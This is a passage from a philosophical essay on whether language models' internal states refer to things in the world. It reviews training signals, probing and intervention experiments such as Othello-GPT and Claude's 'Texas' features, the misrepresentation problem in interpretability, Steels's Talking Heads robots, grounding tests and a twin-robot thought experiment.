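Developers also train models on tasks whose results a computer can check. Suppose a model has to write a program that displays the time in Paris, and a test compares the program's output with a stored answer. The stored answer records what the person who wrote the test believed, so if that person got the time difference wrong, training will weaken states that lead to correct programs.

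If the program only has to run without crashing, though, the computer's behaviour determines what training keeps, and nobody's opinion matters. The computer is part of the world, so this is a better case for states about something beyond text. But those states would be about programs and computers, not Paris.

The city itself can affect which states training favours only if the task involves the city. A delivery robot in Paris, for example, might get a reward only when a sensor registers that a parcel has arrived. If a bridge has closed and no map or article mentions the closure, routes over the bridge still fail, and training weakens the states that favour those routes. The sensor can be wrong, as taste can, but the bridge affects the reward without anyone having to believe anything about it.

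| What training rewards | What directly determines whether the Paris state survives | If Paris changed and nobody noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | Which word comes next | No difference |
| Pleasing human raters | Which answer the raters prefer | No difference, unless a rater checks |
| Matching a stored answer | What the author of the test wrote | No difference |
| Running without a crash | How the computer behaves | No difference |
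| Delivering parcels in Paris | Whether the sensor registers a parcel | The reward could change |

Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss cases like the robot in a 2026 post about their paper, including systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language, the position of the robot's body and records of movements. They argue that training keeps some states in these systems because those states help to choose actions that achieve the intended result. Learning to copy recorded movements is still a kind of prediction, though, so the argument is strongest when the result itself determines which states training keeps.

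Giving a model images or a robot body is not enough on its own to make its internal states about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP has such states, because it was trained only to match images with captions. In SayCan, a language model breaks instructions down into steps for a robot to carry out. The robot's successes and failures never change the model, so having the robot adds nothing to what the model's states are about.

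A model may go through several of these kinds of training, and the same Paris state may survive all of them. The state could then have several contents, as the frog's signal seems to. The case for saying that it is about Paris becomes stronger as more of its history consists of tasks in which the text, people's beliefs and the facts about the city could differ, and success depended on the facts.

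Perhaps none of the obvious answers is quite right. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that because models learn so differently from people, their states may divide up the world in ways that match no human concept. When a model uses search tools, a memory and programs, it may be unclear whether the content belongs to the model or to the larger system. The answer may matter less for a model's competence than it seems. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a model could understand things without having states that are about the world.

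### Five positions and two identical models

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts the wider debate into five positions, which differ over whether models have *inferential semantics* and whether they also have *referential semantics*. Inferential semantics concerns relations among pieces of text, such as that buying a car implies buying a vehicle, while referential semantics connects text with things.

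| Position | Inferential semantics? | Referential semantics? |
|---|---|---|
| All syntax | No | No |
| Inference only | Yes | No |
| Mapping | Yes | Yes, because the model's states match the structure of the world |
| Chains of use | Yes | Yes, because the model belongs to the right chains of communication |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Only after training on human feedback |

Søgaard prefers a sixth position, that all language models have both kinds of semantics and get reference from both matching structure and chains of use. For example, matching structure might fix what colour words refer to, and chains of use might fix what names refer to. The scheme leaves little room for states that refer to something other than the world, such as people's beliefs.

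Søgaard places Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2023 version in the "chatbots only" group. The published version doesn't quite fit there, because it allows that prediction training may sometimes be enough for reference. Søgaard's objection to that group still applies, though. Suppose a model is already so good after prediction training that human feedback leaves every weight unchanged. The models before and after feedback are then identical, yet only the later one would have states that refer. Developers constantly copy models, so two identical copies could differ in this way just because someone made one a day earlier.

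Coelho Mollo and Millière accept something very similar. They imagine a model that, by coincidence, ends prediction training with exactly the weights another model has after both stages. They hold that its states would lack whatever content the other model's states got from human feedback. This is no stranger than what historical theories already imply about Swampman, and anyone who accepts those theories should probably accept it too. But it is awkward for research on real models, because the two models would have the same activations in response to every prompt, and examining their insides could not reveal which of them had states about the world.

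## Tests that look inside a system

Examining a model's activations can show what information they carry and what the model does with that information, but not how the model came to have those activations. Researchers often explain a model's mistakes in these terms. For example, if BERT, a language model from 2018, classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, someone might explain that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks what would make such an explanation true and how to test it.

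She starts from three conditions that many philosophers of cognitive science already accept. A pattern of activations represents a property of the model's input if:

1. *Information.* The activations carry information about the property.
2. *Use.* The model uses that information to perform its task.
3. *Misrepresentation.* The activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding treats these as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a complete theory, and matches each with an experiment.

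### Decoding what a state carries

To test the first condition, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that receives only the model's activations and predicts the property. For "waltzes", the probe would predict whether the word is a noun or a verb. If it does well on sentences it was not trained on, the activations carry the information.

Suppose half the words in the test are nouns and half are verbs. Without the activations, there is one bit of uncertainty about which kind each word is. The information the activations carry about this is one bit minus the uncertainty that remains once we know them. The probe's average error in bits (the average of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the right answer) cannot be lower than the remaining uncertainty. So if the average error is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about whether a word is a noun or a verb.

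A model's activations preserve nearly everything about its input, so a large enough probe could learn grammar from scratch instead of detecting grammar that the model already represents. One safeguard is to give each word a random label and see whether the same kind of probe can learn those labels. If the probe learns them, it can succeed by memorising, and its success with nouns and verbs is much weaker evidence that the model represents grammar.

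*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known use of probes, on Othello-GPT, a network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the squares that the players chose, such as E6, and learned to predict the next one. A list of moves doesn't directly show which squares are black and which are white, because each new disc turns over the opponent's discs that it traps. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. Another network did almost as well when its training data left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so Othello-GPT had not just memorised games.

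Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. At the network's seventh layer, the best probe misclassified only about 1.7 per cent of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26 per cent when the network had random weights, so the probe was not computing the board state on its own.

Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. However, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, found that linear probes work if they sort discs by whether the player about to move owns them, rather than by colour. A probe's results therefore depend partly on which categories the researchers think to try.

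Researchers have also decoded facts about the real world. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama-2 models the names of places and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They then looked for a linear probe, which is a single matrix of weights, that would turn these activations into latitudes and longitudes. *Automatic Mapping of Anatomical Landmarks from Free-Text Using Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Gurnee and Tegmark used places across the world, within the United States and within New York City. The probes recovered the places' locations, and similar probes recovered dates.

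Later work extends these findings. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reports on 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and on 17,381 American places. Its method looks for curved arrangements of activations as well as straight lines, and found curved ones for both time and space in a Llama-2 model. The method in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) needs only the vector that a model outputs for a text, not the activations of its inner layers.

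These results show that text alone can give a model a great deal of information about the world, but not that the model uses it. The researchers supplied the true coordinates and built the probe, and the model may have no part that does what the probe does.

### Changing a state and watching the output

Researchers test the second condition by removing the information from the activations and checking whether the model does worse in the way they would expect. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children", and gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If it is using information that the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two probabilities closer together. If the model switched to "was" instead, it would also do worse, but probably because the removal had disturbed information about tense.

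This example shows why Harding also requires the change to preserve information about other properties. The same activations carry information about many properties, so trying to remove information about one may damage information about another. Harding proposes training probes for the other properties too, and choosing a change that barely affects their predictions. Nobody can check every property, so the evidence is always a matter of degree.

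Li and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello-GPT, but replaced information instead of removing it. They adjusted the activations until their probe detected a different disc on one square. If they did this at only one layer, the next layer could restore the original disc from information they had not altered. They therefore repeated the change at each later layer, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

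The test covered 1,000 positions that could arise in a real game and 1,000 that could not. Without the change, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors for the possible positions and 2.59 for the impossible ones, judged against the altered boards. With the change, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06. The impossible positions are the stronger evidence, since they could not have appeared in the network's training data. The network seems to work out legal moves from something that functions as a board.

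In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic ran a comparable experiment on a language model that people were using. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first identify the state as Texas and then find the capital of Texas. They tested this in four steps:

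1. They built a more interpretable approximation of the model out of 30 million *features*, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept.
2. They labelled groups of features by looking at the texts that activated them. One group was active for texts about Texas, and another when the model was about to name a capital.
3. They suppressed each group in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states.
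4. They suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features, which they had found using a sentence about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento".

The last step is the most convincing, because damaging a model at random could stop it from outputting "Austin" but would be very unlikely to make it output "Sacramento". The model also seems to have a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", alongside the one through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, so the example shows that such intermediate states exist but not how common they are.

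As with the Paris state, the experiment doesn't settle whether the "Texas" features are about the place or about how people write about it, because we would expect replacing "Texas" with "California" to produce "Sacramento" either way.

### Good predictions without the law behind them

A model may predict very well without having learned what we would expect. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² (the share of variation in the true values that the predictions account for) above 0.9999 out of a maximum of 1. A physicist could make the same predictions from Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

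They tested whether the network had learned anything like this law by training it further to output the force on each planet. A network that already relied on masses and distances should have needed only a few examples, but its answers were poor. They then used a program to search for a formula that described the network's answers on each of five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on only one of the masses and not on distance. When they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a much simpler model, the same search found Newton's law all five times, so the search method did not cause the failure.

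Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello. They assigned each board a 0 or a 1 at random, trained a network further on 100 examples, and tested it on new lists of moves. A network that generalised from the board should output the same number for any two lists that lead to the same board, and often different numbers for lists that lead to different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their main type of network scored 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves, but only 0.46 when the legal moves were the same. They suggest that such networks recover only "enough of" the board to determine which moves are legal.

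This is consistent with the earlier probes, which recovered nearly the whole board. A network can carry information about every square and use the squares that matter for predicting the next move, yet not rely on the board when it learns a new task. Harding's second condition concerns a particular task, so evidence that a network uses a state for one task isn't evidence that it will use that state for another.

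The network's failure with gravity also depended on how researchers had set it up. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues point out in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens. The network had to learn that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring positions, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues trained new networks directly on the coordinates of simpler orbits and varied how many past positions each network received.

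| Positions the network could see | Decoding the force (R²) | Decoding the shape of the orbit (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the first network had learned Newton's approach, which calculates the force at each moment, and that the second had learned the astronomer Johannes Kepler's, which describes orbits as ellipses without explaining them. The second network predicted more accurately, so better prediction did not mean a better model of the force.

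Their conclusion goes a little beyond their evidence. All their simulated planets orbited the same central mass, so two successive positions are enough to work out both the force and the ellipse. Each network therefore had all the information about the force and the ellipse, and the probes show only which was easier to extract. To show that the first network calculates its predictions from the force, they would also have to change the decoded force and check that the planet's predicted path changes to match.

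### Why error is the hardest condition

Harding's test for misrepresentation is to correct the activations and see whether the output improves. If BERT rejects the sentence about John because it misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb, changing the activations to indicate a noun should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. If the correction makes no difference, the explanation was wrong.

This works well for nouns and verbs because we already know what the answer should be. It works less well when we are trying to find out what a state means. Suppose we show a network 1,000 photographs, of which 400 are of dogs, 100 are of foxes and 500 are of neither. The state D is active for all the dogs and for 20 foxes in poor light. We can compare three labels for D:

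| Label | Photographs on which D and the label disagree | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 20 | 98% |
| Dog or fox | 80 | 92% |
| Dog, or fox in poor light | 0 | 100% |

If we give D the label that best fits the data, D has never been wrong, which is the disjunction problem again. When a fox triggers D, we cannot tell from the data alone whether D means "dog" and is wrong, or means "dog or fox" and is right.

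Changing D doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose D turns on a light. One farmer uses the light to decide when to let her dogs in, and another uses an identical device to keep both dogs and foxes away from his chickens. A fox passes each camera at dusk, and both lights come on. Switching D off would improve the result for the first farmer but make it worse for the second. Harding's test would find an error in the first device but not in the second, although they are physically identical.

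The difference comes from the task, which Harding takes as given so that researchers can test claims about representation without first solving the symbol grounding problem. This is reasonable for her purposes, but her test therefore relies on a standard of success that it doesn't establish. She also accepts that if two properties always occurred together in training, there may be no fact about which of them a state represents.

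*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that we should drop the third condition, because representation and misrepresentation don't by themselves explain a system's successes and failures. This seems right about diagnosis, since we can have good evidence that a state represents something before we have seen it be wrong. But a state that could not be wrong would still be more like smoke as a sign of fire than like a belief.

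#### The barrier and the replies to it

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues that most research on the insides of neural networks ignores this problem. In the essay, a dialogue, John and Steve imagine a network with a state for horses that also activates on a picture of a cow at night. Researchers who look for whatever correlates with the state may conclude that it stands for a strange mixture of things, when the network has made a mistake. Steve adds that we can call this a mistake because we have a standard for what the network should do, but a state with underived content would have to be wrong "by its own lights".

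They suggest borrowing Millikan's solution and asking what training selected the state to do, not just what it does now. John doubts this is the right answer, but thinks it at least shows that the problem is not hopeless.

One proposal is that the network is mistaken if the state leads it to make bad predictions. If someone takes a cow for a horse, she will expect to see a horse when she shines a torch on it. If she is equally ready to see brown fur or black and white patches, her state may just mean "horse or cow at night". This is the most useful reply for experimenters, because they can check what a state leads a network to predict. But the problem remains, because the prediction is another internal state, and we need to know why it means "brown fur" and not "brown fur, or whatever turns up".

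Another reader pointed out that past selection may not show that responding to a cow at night is an error. If no ancestor ever saw a cow at night, nothing selected against responding to one, and the response is as much a side effect of past success as the response to any new horse. The reader suggested looking at future selection instead, so that the response is an error if the system will later lose it because of the trouble it causes. The meaning of a state would then depend on what happens afterwards, which is harder to accept for a horse detector than for a name. This test also can't be applied to a network that nobody will ever train again.

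A third reply was that the researchers may have made the mistake. If a feature labelled "cat" is also active for raccoons, the network may not distinguish the two, or the method for finding features may have picked out the wrong pattern. Later layers may also correct the error, as they did in Othello-GPT when they restored the altered disc. This reply is a good practical warning that an apparent misrepresentation in one layer need not be an error by the whole network.

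Someone else doubted that a network needs a horse detector to recognise horses. It could recognise them perfectly by combining many states, each of which responds to an odd collection of things, such as horses, cows at night and submarines. Training would then have selected the combination, and none of the states would need to mean "horse" by itself.

In practice, safety researchers rely on labels to predict how a network will behave in new situations, and "horse" and "horse or cow at night" lead to different predictions about what further training will change. One reader argued that these researchers need to know only what a network will do, and that a confused state causes the same behaviour whatever we call it. That is true if they can describe the behaviour completely.

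### What the tests establish on each theory

The same experiment can support different conclusions because theories disagree about what gives a state its content.

| Test | Informational theories | Functional theories | Structural theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a property with a probe | Shows that the state carries the information, but not which of its causes it is about | Shows that the state could have the function of carrying the information | Can reveal a match between activations and things |
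| Changing the state | Adds little about content, which depends mainly on what causes the state | Shows what the rest of the system does with the state | Can show that the system relies on the match, if the change alters relations among states |
| Training the system on a new task | Shows how easily the system can draw on the information | Suggests which distinctions the original training required | Shows how much of the structure carries over |
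| Finding an error | Requires a way to choose among the state's causes | Requires knowing the state's function | Requires knowing which thing each state is paired with |

For an informational theory such as Usher's, decoded places and dates are direct evidence, although his theory also requires comparing a state's connection to Paris with its connections to everything else, including the word "Paris". To apply Fodor's theory, we would also have to know whether the state's connection to text depends on its connection to the city or the other way round, and no probe has tested that.

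The decoded maps are most useful to structural theories. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as ideally a *homomorphism*, which is close to a structural correspondence. A model whose activations preserve the layout of American cities comes close to this ideal. But on Shea's version of the view, the model must also exploit the layout. An experiment could test this by moving the model's state for Denver to where its state for Boston should be and checking whether its answers about distances and directions changed to match. The "Texas" experiment replaced one state with another but did not test relations such as distance and direction.

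Interventions are most informative for functional theories, because they show how the rest of a system responds to a state. Li and colleagues deliberately created something close to an error by changing a network's internal board so that it differed from the real one. The network's predictions then followed the internal board. On Millikan's theory, whether this misrepresented the board or only the legal moves depends on which of them explains why training kept the state. Findings by Vafa and colleagues give some support to the legal moves as the explanation, because networks were worst at telling boards apart when the same moves were legal on both.

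Settling such questions therefore requires studying training as well as activations. This is much easier for a network than for a frog, because developers can keep a record of every example and repeat the training with some of them changed. If the dog network often met foxes in poor light, and training penalised it for calling them dogs, then D's remaining responses to foxes are errors on a functional theory. If it never met a fox, the record fits both "dog" and "dog or fox in poor light". One reader of *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* suggested the cleaner experiment of training small networks in conditions that reward an unreliable detector. For example, if training penalised missing a dog much more heavily than a false alarm, the best detector might respond to many foxes. Researchers would know in advance what the detector was for and how often it should be wrong, and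 could check whether their methods for labelling states gave the right answer.

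## Tests of what a system does

The simplest way to test whether a system refers to things is to ask it about them, but a language model's correct answers are weaker evidence than they seem, since the model may give the right answer just because it is likely text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple code correctly 51 per cent of the time when the message was a probable sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was an improbable one. It also describes models that can explain an ABAB rhyme scheme but, when using one, make mistakes that a person who could explain it would never make.

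Wrong answers don't prove much either. Putnam could not pick out an elm, but his word "elm" still referred to elms. Wrong answers do show what the right ones depended on, which in the decoding task was partly how probable the text was. A more useful test is therefore to change the thing a word is supposed to refer to, keep the text the same, and check whether the system's behaviour changes.

### Testing robots as well as conversation

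Alan Turing's 1950 test involved only typed conversation. Harnad proposed testing robotic capacity as well. To pass, a system would have to match people's ability to recognise, sort, handle and describe the things its words are about.

This is a better test, but people can fail it for words they use to refer. Putnam would fail it for elms, and someone blind from birth would fail it for colours. A robot might also pass part of it only because its designers had done the difficult work. In the early 1970s, a robot called Shakey could obey a command to go into the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner. It built a model of its surroundings, interpreted the sentence and planned a route. In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, the AI researcher Steels (2008) objects that programmers had decided what counted as "big" and as a "pyramid", so the meanings came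 from them. He thinks the same is true of robots that learn from labelled examples, because people choose the examples and supply the words. In his view, a real solution would be a robot that develops its own concepts and words.

### The Talking Heads

Steels had already tried to build such robots. Steels (2015), in *The Talking Heads experiment*, describes a series of public installations that ran from 1999 to 2001 in Antwerp, Brussels, Paris, Tokyo, London and other cities. At each site, two movable cameras faced a whiteboard covered with coloured shapes. The agents were programs that travelled over the internet from site to site and took turns controlling the cameras. Two agents at a time played a guessing game:

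1. The speaker captures an image of part of the board, divides it into objects and chooses one as the topic.
2. It looks for a category that fits the topic but nothing else in view.
3. It sends the hearer its word for that category. If it has no word, it makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabaku".
4. The hearer finds the category it associates with the word, applies it to its own image and points to the object that fits.
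5. If the hearer has pointed to the topic, both agents raise their scores for that pairing of word and category and lower the scores of its rivals. If not, the pairing loses ground, and the hearer can guess a new meaning from the scene.

The agents also had to develop the categories. Suppose the board shows a triangle and a rectangle. On scales from 0 to 1, the triangle's horizontal position is 0.35 and the rectangle's is 0.70, but both have a greyness of 0.33. Halving the greyness scale doesn't distinguish them, but halving the horizontal scale does, so the speaker can describe the triangle as on the left. Agents divided their scales more or less at random, into halves, quarters and so on, and dropped the divisions that didn't help in the game.

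The agents built up a shared vocabulary. In three scenes, for example, pairs of agents successfully used "gofubo" for the object on the right. Visitors could teach their agents human words, but those words didn't always keep their meanings. A French speaker introduced "droite", which came to mean "to the right", then "at the bottom", and then "very much to the right". Steels acknowledges that keeping the installations running left too little time to collect and analyse data, so the evidence is more limited than it might have been.

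The game goes beyond the sexton's lanterns because nobody gave the agents a list of states to signal about. It also gives us good reason to say that their words are about objects on the board and not about images. The cameras stood about a metre apart, so the two agents never had the same image, and neither could inspect the other's. They succeeded only when the hearer pointed to the object the speaker was talking about.

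Success in the game doesn't always settle what a word means. If every green object on the board is also the smallest, one agent can use "sesubipu" for green things and another for small things without any misunderstanding. A scene with a large green object would expose the difference. Without such a scene, neither agent would have a reason in the game to change, and it would be unclear which meaning the shared word had.

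Steels concluded that the symbol grounding problem had been solved and took the agents' increasing success in such games as the objective test of this claim. One objection is that people still designed the scales, the game and the scoring. Steels could reply that evolution likewise gave us our senses and rewards, and that nobody decided what "gofubo" would mean. A more serious objection is that the result may not extend very far. According to *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, the step from signs for things to relations among symbols needs the most research. Harnad needed that step to get from "horse" and "stripes" to "zebra". The Talking Heads seem to have solved the problem for a few simple descriptions of things in view, which is less than Steels claimed but more than Shakey achieved.

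### Starting with text and adding a few examples

Language models start with many relations among words and little contact with anything else. *Syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified* compares this kind of situation to having a detailed encyclopaedia written in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody can read. The encyclopaedia is nearly useless until someone finds a short text in both Linear A and English, which makes the whole encyclopaedia readable.

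Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a few examples could do the same for language models. They used GPT-3 and four smaller models, all trained only on text. Each prompt contained small grids of zeros with a single 1, each labelled with a direction, and the model had to label a new grid. A 1 in the middle of the top row was "north". In a harder version, the examples covered only some directions, such as north, east and northeast, and the model had to name others, such as south and west. They repeated the tests with colour names and the three numbers that specify each colour on a screen.

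The models might simply have remembered such labels from web pages, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated them. If the right-hand side of the grid is now "north", the bottom should be "east". In another condition they assigned the labels at random, which destroyed the relations among them. GPT-3's first answer was correct this often:

| Task | True labels | Rotated labels | Random labels | Guessing among the terms |
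|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Left", "up" and similar terms in new grids | 45% | 44% | 16% | 16% |
| Compass directions in new grids | 43% | 46% | 18% | 13% |
| Compass directions missing from the examples | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours from a region missing from the examples | 23% | 21% | 11% | Under 1% |

The smaller models did little better than guessing on directions. The scoring was generous, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red", and GPT-3 is now an old model. The comparison between columns matters more than the scores. GPT-3 did about as well with rotated labels as with true ones, so it was using the relations between the words, not just remembered pairs.

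Rotating the grid preserves those relations, so they cannot determine which side is north. As in Putnam's permutation argument, something outside the structure has to rule out the other interpretations, and here a few examples did. Directions suit this method unusually well because, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note, each is defined by its relation to the others.

But the grids were also text, so the examples connected words with other text, not with places. It is also unclear what "north" refers to when GPT-3 uses it for the right-hand side of a rotated grid. The answer is true if the prompt has given the word a new use, as when someone coins a name. But if the word keeps its usual English reference, the answer is false, although Patel and Pavlick scored it as correct.

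### Which features of concepts text leaves out

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They asked four models to rate about 4,442 words on scales that people had used in earlier studies. Some scales covered features such as how pleasant or exciting something is. Others covered how much people experience it through each sense, or through actions with each part of the body. For "flower", each model rated how exciting flowers are and how much people experience them by smelling.

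The next test was whether each model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with each other. Four models and 18 scales gave 72 comparisons. The models showed no sign of doing worse than people in 16 of 28 comparisons on non-sensory features, 4 of 24 on sensory features and 2 of 20 on bodily actions. All six of those results on sensory features and bodily actions came from GPT-4, which had learned from images as well as text. The more closely a feature was related to vision, the more GPT-4 tended to improve on the text-only GPT-3.5. Google's Gemini showed a weaker form of this pattern against the text-only PaLM. This is only suggestive evidence that images helped, since the models in each pair also differed in other ways.

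These differences are better evidence of what the models had learned about flowers than of whether their word "flower" refers to flowers. Someone with no sense of smell might give unusual ratings to "rose" and "lilac" and still be talking about roses and lilacs. Xu and colleagues also suggest that people may seldom describe bodily actions in text. If so, some of the gap comes from what people leave out of their writing, and it might shrink if the models were trained on different text.

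### Errors about pictures

Most leading models now accept images, but visual perception remains a weak point. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Across all models, 73 per cent of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31 per cent of wrong answers, and miscounting for 23 per cent.

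An AI model assigned these causes, and a model from another company put the share of visual errors at 72 per cent. That share also depends on the questions. An image was included in 58 per cent of the prompts, and the researchers kept only questions that some model had already got wrong. On a different set of visual puzzles, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributed 53 per cent of errors to perception and 41 per cent to failures to infer things the picture didn't directly show.

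A model that counts four mugs when there are five has made a mistake about those mugs, so the error is no reason to deny that its answer is about them. In 173 of the 303 cases where a model miscounted, its answer was close, such as off by one. This suggests that the picture affected the answer, as it should if the answer is about what the picture shows.

More reasoning helped Google's Gemini 4 Carbon much less with pictures than with symbols. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model answered all four versions of a question correctly on four tries each. Raising Gemini's reasoning effort from low to high increased this rate from 55 to 98 per cent for mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67 to 70 per cent for visual ones.

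### Adding one source of correction at a time

Reynolds bases a test on a similar idea, that an addition to a model should improve only the tasks for which it supplies something missing. Searching records should help with recent or obscure facts that someone has written down. A camera should help with what is visible, but not with quantities that must be measured with a calibrated instrument. Having a model compare several of its own answers should make it more consistent, but doesn't provide an independent check on the facts. Training on people's ratings should improve a model's conversation before it improves its accuracy.

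In the main experiment, a medical model answers two sets of questions, with or without a search tool and with or without a measuring tool. The answers to the first set are in guidelines or other records, while the second set requires a current measurement or observation of a patient. Search should help mainly with the first set and measurement mainly with the second. If search alone improved answers to both sets equally, that would count against Reynolds's distinctions.

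A further experiment compares two systems for checking a model's answers. Both have the same information and are equally accurate, but one comes from the same line of models as the model it checks, and the other was trained separately. Reynolds predicts that whichever checker repeats fewer of the original model's mistakes will be more useful. Another experiment compares a live connection to a database with a frozen copy. The two should differ only after someone updates the database.

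Reynolds has tried the analysis only on simulated data, so these are still predictions about real systems. Each addition might instead help because it supplies relevant information. Reynolds accepts that behaviour alone cannot decide between the two explanations if "information" can include everything about how the system checks and uses it. Researchers would then also have to examine where the information travels and which parts share the same errors.

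If the predictions are right, the tests would show which things can correct a system now. That matters directly if reference requires live feedback. If it doesn't, the tests leave open what the system's words refer to when nothing can correct them.

### An experiment with twins

The theories disagree most clearly when two systems are the same inside and only their surroundings differ. We could turn Putnam's Twin Earth into an experiment by training two identical robots, A and B, in separate rooms. Each room contains small blue capsules that the people there have named "dax". The capsules in A's room contain wax, which a charger burns to power the robot. Those in B's room contain salt, which a different charger uses to produce the same amount of power. The capsules look, feel and weigh the same, and the robots hear identical recordings of the word. Both robots learn to say "dax" when they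 see a capsule and to take it to the charger, and then they exchange rooms.

Real cameras and motors would introduce small differences between the robots, so keeping them exactly alike would be easier in a simulation, although the capsules would then be simulated too.

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that meaning comes from *conceptual role*, which depends on how internal states relate to each other. A and B have the same internal states, so "dax" has the same conceptual role in both.

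| Theory | A's "dax" after training | B's "dax" after training | A calls a salt capsule "dax" just after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of use (Kripke, Putnam) | Wax capsules | Salt capsules | False |
| Learning period (Dretske) | Either kind | Either kind | True |
| Asymmetric dependence (Fodor) | Wax capsules | Salt capsules | No clear answer, since both kinds now cause the word |
| Success in training (Millikan, Papineau, Shea) | Wax capsules, or perhaps any fuel | Salt capsules, or perhaps any fuel | False, or true if "dax" means fuel |
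| What the senses respond to (Neander) | Small blue capsules | Small blue capsules | True |
| Present roles (Cummins) | Whatever powers A now, so wax capsules | Whatever powers B now, so salt capsules | True, because salt capsules now power A |
| Structure alone | No answer, since both kinds fit | No answer, since both kinds fit | No answer |
| Conceptual role (Piantadosi and Hill) | Same meaning as B's | Same meaning as A's | Not settled by role alone |

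The entries for chains of use assume that people in each room named a kind of capsule by what it contains, and that a robot can borrow a word from them. Historical theories also allow A's word to change its reference, as "Madagascar" did, if A stays in the new room long enough.

No behavioural test can decide between the answers in the last column while the capsules seem the same. A and B are in the same internal state and receive the same signals, so A does in B's old room exactly what B would have done there. Their activations are also identical, so examining those wouldn't help. An experimenter would have to look at the records to find out that A learned from wax capsules.

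Behaviour can still show whether a robot meets the conditions some theories set. Suppose we fill some new capsules with sand, so that they provide no power, and put a small scratch on each. Both robots will presumably learn to leave them alone. If "dax" means "fuel", the robots should also stop calling the scratched capsules "dax", but if it means "small blue capsule", they should keep doing so. If a robot stopped, someone could still argue that "dax" had meant "small blue capsule" and that the robot had changed its meaning, so the result would be evidence but not proof.

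Putnam thought English speakers in 1750 were interested in the hidden nature of things, and we could also test the robots for this interest. We would give each robot a scanner that shows what is inside a capsule, along with one capsule from its original room. If A now applies "dax" only to wax capsules and B only to salt ones, each is using the word for things of the same kind as its sample. If both still call every blue capsule "dax", the contents don't affect how they use the word.

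The first result would not show what each robot had meant all along, although it would seem to. The robots were identical until we handed them the samples, so if we had switched the samples beforehand, A would have picked out the salt capsules and B the wax ones.
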